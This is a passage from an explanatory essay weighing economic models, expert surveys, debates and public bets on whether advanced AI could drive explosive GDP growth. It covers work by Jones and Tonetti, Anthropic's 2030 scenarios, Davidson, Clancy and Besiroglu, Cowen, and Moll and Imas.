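where h is the yearly improvement in people's productivity at their tasks, x is the automation rate, σ is the elasticity and g is the economy's initial growth rate. Above one, growth explodes. With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, σ at 0.3 and g at 3 percent, Φ is just below one. In the computer-industry version it is about two.

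Φ would exceed one if the automation rate were 1.75 percent instead of 1.7, and ChatGPT's estimates are not nearly accurate enough to distinguish between those rates. Φ would also exceed one if the elasticity were 0.5. The historical data therefore cannot show whether growth would eventually explode. They better support the claim that an acceleration would be slow if automation continued at its past pace. In the first simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of them.

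*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI. New ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model does not separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot speed up its own development specifically. It also lacks digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey doubts that parameters estimated from past decades would stay the same once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

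The computer-industry simulation partly addresses this by making all machines improve faster, but it does not direct research at bottlenecks either. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Nobody knows how much sooner the acceleration would come until someone adds the extensions to the model and refits it to data.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor traces nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to robots. They think people will still do some tasks for several decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to do most physical work as well as people by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. If the robot forecast is right, the historical automation rate is no longer a useful guide. The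 post supports that forecast mainly with AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which is weaker evidence about physical work.

### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, presents three scenarios for the US economy without attaching probabilities to them. The researchers choose how much of the economy's work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity, and their model calculates the consequences up to 2030. Jones, one of the five authors, has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June, according to a note in a Chinese translation of his essay on AI.

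| Scenario | Share of all work done with AI in 2030 | Productivity gain on that work | GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | 35 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 57 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Extreme | 30 percent | 123 percent | 15.4 percent |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, with a TFP gain of 0.7 percent by 2030. This may be too cautious. For their starting values, Korinek and colleagues estimate that people already used AI for about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, nearly a third of the share that Acemoglu expected AI to affect over ten years.

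The extreme scenario can be compared with GATE at the point where AI does 30 percent of the work. One model gives growth of 15 percent at that point and the other more than 20. Their estimates of the effect of automation differ much less than their headline forecasts suggest, and the main uncertainty is how soon automation will happen. It would be extraordinarily fast for AI's share of all work to rise from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, which is slightly below the substantial scenario.

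Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason their forecasts stop at 2030.

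In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower. Wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

In their 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined what happens to wages if automation continues beyond that point. If machines eventually do everything people can do, output grows faster but wages collapse. Wages can start to fall even earlier if automation outpaces investment in new capital. But if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages can rise indefinitely.

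The forecasts compare as follows.

| Model | Horizon | Key assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | AI cuts costs on 4.6 percent of the economy | 0.07 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | AI cuts costs on 30 percent of the economy | 0.7 points a year added to TFP growth |
| *GATE*, default | 2027 | The world invests about a quarter of its output in AI | 23 percent |
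| *GATE*, added frictions | When AI has automated 40 percent of tasks | Less investment, and displaced workers do not change tasks | 12 percent |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trend | 2075 | Automation continues as it has since 1950 | 2.5 percent |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 2040 | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | Nearly 10 percent, unbounded by about 2060 |
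| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | AI does 4, 12 or 30 percent of all work | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent |

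## Expert surveys, public debates and bets

Economists can also forecast growth without a model, which lets them allow for laws, habits and politics that are hard to put into equations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies or policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

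The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year through 2029, about half a percentage point more than government agencies and private firms typically forecast. Respondents then forecast growth again under each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth.

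| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 3.5 percent applies to a period some 15 years after such machines would first exist, so a short delay in adopting them cannot explain why the figure is so low. In written answers, economists most often cited much longer delays, like those that followed electricity and the personal computer. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

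Respondents gave these answers before most of the advances of 2026, and many might now put the chance of rapid progress above 14 percent. The overall forecasts depend on that chance and are therefore out of date. The forecasts that are conditional on rapid progress already include better AI, so they remain more useful. They also suggest that better AI alone would not persuade most economists of Davidson's view. Going by the medians, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point.

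Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This contradicts Shulman's impression that his dispute with economists is largely about whether such AI will exist.

The survey is still weak evidence about an event with no precedent. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting growth in an economy run by machines. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, so the pooled results cannot show how much probability respondents gave to growth of 30 percent.

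Answers also seem to depend on the question. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers matched their "substantial" scenario from the previous section, in which growth reaches 5.4 percent in 2030. In the other survey, the public forecast average growth of only 2.4 percent through 2029. People may expect a great deal from AI without working out what that would imply for growth.

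### The reviews of Davidson's report

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review Davidson's 2021 report, and Davidson later acknowledged that two of them thought explosive growth was much less likely than he did. One was Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, a co-author of the bottleneck model, who called 30 percent growth "very unlikely".

Jones objected to the argument that because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it could do so again, to 30 percent. If early growth was really 0.03 percent, then growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300 percent growth plausible. Jones thought the record showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to poor data, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss the 3 percent growth that later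 arrived. His reply is a good reason to treat 30 percent growth as possible, but not to expect it.

Jones also doubted that an economy could replace its equipment fast enough. Productivity would have to double every two and a half years, which would require changes as large as the shift from stables to airports. People who own the old equipment or have the old skills would resist. Davidson answered that AI could first expand services that need little new infrastructure, such as teaching, medical advice and software, and that it could also guide less skilled workers through practical jobs in real time.

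How much growth could come from services depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson used an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds and got a fourfold rise. At 30 percent growth, the economy would reach Jones's limit in about 18 months and Davidson's in just over five years. After that, growth could stay high only if AI took on other kinds of work. Davidson thinks it would, by designing robots or finding ways to extend life.

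Davidson also suggested that gross world product could rise enormously even if the best technology did not improve. Average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million, so bringing everyone up to $1 million would raise output a hundredfold. Jones replied that corruption, conflict and insecure property rights already keep poor countries from adopting existing technology, and he saw no account of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson pointed out that skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries, which suggests that a shortage of skills explains part of the income gap between rich and poor countries. AI could relieve that shortage, but the rest of the gap would remain.

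By the end of the exchange, Jones accepted that a decade of 30 percent growth was more plausible than indefinite growth at that rate.

### Regulation, experiments and adoption

*The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a debate in the magazine Asterisk, covers the practical obstacles to explosive growth. Matt Clancy is an economist who was then at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu is Erdil's co-author. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or roughly 20 percent a year, sustained for a decade. Assuming AI could do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

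Clancy expects many small obstacles to add up. One is regulation, such as clinical trials for new drugs, planning permission for buildings, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Besiroglu replied that AI would be so valuable that people would have very strong reasons to change such rules or get around them. He also estimated that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a model that only the largest companies can afford to train today would cost one ten-thousandth as much in a decade, and governments could hardly stop people from training it.

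Even if training is cheap, however, regulators can still hold up new drugs and power stations. Besiroglu himself noted that regulation has probably held back nuclear energy and human genetic modification, and he was not confident about the outcome. Davidson made a stronger argument in his exchange with Jones. He argued that if even one region let machines run its economy, it would grow so fast that others would have to copy it or see their share of world output shrink. Regulation would then be more of a delay than a permanent barrier, provided the region could get enough chips, energy and raw materials.

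Experiments take time even if AI makes thinking abundant. Crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and engineers have to build and test a rocket to learn why it fails. Besiroglu suggested testing tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once, designing experiments better and replacing some with simulations. Parallel testing would work well where researchers can list the options in advance, but it would help less where each experiment depends on the result of the last. A drug trial that follows patients for five years also takes five years however many drugs it includes. Clancy considered most of Besiroglu's proposals speculative.

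He also pointed out that machines had already taken over much of the work on docks and assembly lines without growth accelerating. Besiroglu, like Shulman, answered that past machines replaced only a small part of human work, and added that firms had to reorganise at great expense to use them. He argued that AI that could do whatever a person can would fit into existing workplaces more easily and could take over many tasks at once. Output could still rise ten- or a hundredfold, he argued, even if a quarter of tasks remained beyond AI. For that case, the formula in the theory section gives a sixteenfold rise with an elasticity of 0.5, if everyone moves to the remaining tasks. That is growth of 32 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, but only about 10 percent a year if it takes thirty.

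So far, adoption looks more like Clancy's account. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on overall productivity to be small, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes. But Besiroglu's argument is about AI that can replace a worker outright, and these firms mostly use AI as a tool.

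### Cowen's half a percentage point

Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise growth by about half a percentage point a year, which would make income 16 to 22 percent higher after 30 to 40 years than it would otherwise have been. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he calls the half-point estimate "very much a guess". He bases it partly on the software boom of the late 1990s, which he says in Sana Labs' interview *Tyler Cowen* raised US productivity growth by about that much.

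He is optimistic about the technology but has doubts about everyone who has to use it, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute his view. He roughly estimates that government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations make up half the US economy, and he thinks they could take 30 years to adopt AI properly. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator would still have to approve them. Where people and AI work together, he expects the people to limit the results and much of the extra intelligence to be wasted.

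Patel challenged Cowen on this in a 2024 interview, arguing that wages in slow-moving services rise because workers are scarce, and that AI would end the scarcity by giving every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that energy, law and other scarce things would then matter more. He said that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, even though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

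Patel then asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled. Cowen was not sure that growth would noticeably change. Yet he agreed that today's economy could not exist with a tenth of today's population, because, he said, shrinking does more harm than growing does good. He gave little evidence for this asymmetry, and it conflicts with standard growth models, which he rejects as too dependent on population. Patel also cited China's decades of 10 percent growth, while granting that China was catching up with richer countries. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. This is a better answer than the asymmetry, because a rich country would have to invent most of what it needed to grow that fast.

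Cowen also warns that growth statistics can miss a transformation. In his Marginal Revolution blog post *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, he noted that electricity and mass consumption transformed life in the fifty years after 1870 without extraordinary growth figures. AI could likewise change daily life enormously while growth stayed far below 30 percent.

### Who would buy the output?

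Another of Davidson's reviewers applied the bottleneck argument to consumer demand. When refrigerators become cheap, a family still buys only one and spends the savings on holidays, surgery or restaurant meals, which are harder to produce more efficiently. The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in output close to zero, and the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20 percent. Davidson replied that billions of people are still poor and that demand for better health may have no limit. The reviewer agreed that both could keep demand growing, possibly for decades.

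People might also work less. Basil Halperin, an economist who later worked on the 2026 survey, told Understanding AI in *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that they probably would if everything became cheap. Working less would slow growth while production still needed people, but it would matter little under full automation.

Demand appears twice among the five assumptions that, according to Moll and Imas, must all hold for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years:

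1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption fails if people's spending shifts to things that machines cannot fully supply, such as messy jobs, goods that depend on a scarce physical input, and services that people value because a person provides them. For example, people still pay for live concerts even though they can stay home and listen to the best recordings ever made.

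The third assumption could fail if people lose their wages faster than new jobs appear. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition makes this worse. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate even when all of them would do better by holding back, and the paper proposes a tax on automation to correct this. But owners of machines also spend and invest, so an economy can grow quickly even while labour's share of income falls, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

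Moll and Imas's fifth assumption may be unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy that could make workers cheaply enough would grow explosively without any new technology. The first two assumptions are harder to do without.

Moll and Imas also recommend considering future income levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent. Most people would find a tenfold increase hard to believe, and Moll and Imas use that reaction to check forecasts such as the one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent. The exercise can catch careless forecasts, but it cannot settle what is possible, because people in 1600 would have found modern incomes equally hard to believe.

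### Timelines and bets

In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu still thought that full automation was decades away, though they expected explosive growth to follow it. Progress since then has weakened the case for that timeline, at least for work done on a computer. Even Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will soon reach double digits, wrote in September 2026 that AI's abilities were already exploding, and linked to an OpenAI announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous problem in mathematics. Robots able to do most physical work could still take much longer. Faster AI progress does not confirm that explosive growth would follow full automation, but if it would, it could come sooner than Erdil and Besiroglu expected.

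Ben Moll has bet that growth will stay well below explosive rates until at least 2034. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The bet uses the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

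| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll, an economist | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side would win $240,000 or lose $60,000, so it would break even on average with a 20 percent chance of winning. If all five care only about the money, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen must think the chance is above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho must think it is below.

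Even that conclusion is uncertain, because money would be worth less to the winners in a world that had just become much richer. Someone who thought the chance was 25 percent might therefore refuse the bet. MacAskill would give his winnings to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks, so he may value the money differently. The stakes of five people are also much weaker evidence of general opinion than prices in a large market would be.

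The 15 percent threshold is half the rate that counts as explosive. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 percent in 2030, which is almost exactly the threshold after subtracting population growth. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett's bet on 30 percent growth by 2043 tests explosive growth more directly, and allows ten more years to build the robots, factories and power stations that such growth would need. Someone who expects full automation in the late 2030s could reasonably side with Moll on the first bet and with Barnett on the second.
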